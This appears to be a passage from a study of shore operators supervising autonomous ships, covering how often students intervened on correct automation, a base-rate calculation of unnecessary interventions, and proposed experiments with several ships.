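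The students did well in simple traffic and worse in complicated traffic. In one scenario, five of the seven took over from automation that was acting correctly. Two of those interventions brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel without the students realising it. Students who felt they understood the automation's reasoning were no more accurate than the others, which is another reason not to rely on operators' own ratings.

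The proportion of mistakes in the experiment matters when applying these scores to a real centre. Suppose an operator has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent. If the automation is wrong in half of all conflicts, 90 per cent of the operator's interventions are necessary. If it is wrong in one conflict in 100, the proportion is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8 per cent

The operator would make eleven unnecessary interventions for every necessary one. With several ships, each unnecessary intervention would take attention away from the rest of the fleet. Real operators would probably learn to intervene less often as they saw the automation succeed, but they might then miss more of its mistakes.

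The students supervised one ship at a time and entered the bridge only after the warning. This resembles the position of a shore operator who has been busy with another ship, except that the students had no other ship to supervise. Running the same scenarios with one, three and six ships would show whether supervising more ships leads to more missed mistakes, more unnecessary interventions, or both. A better alarm might reduce missed mistakes, but more alarms could easily increase unnecessary interventions.
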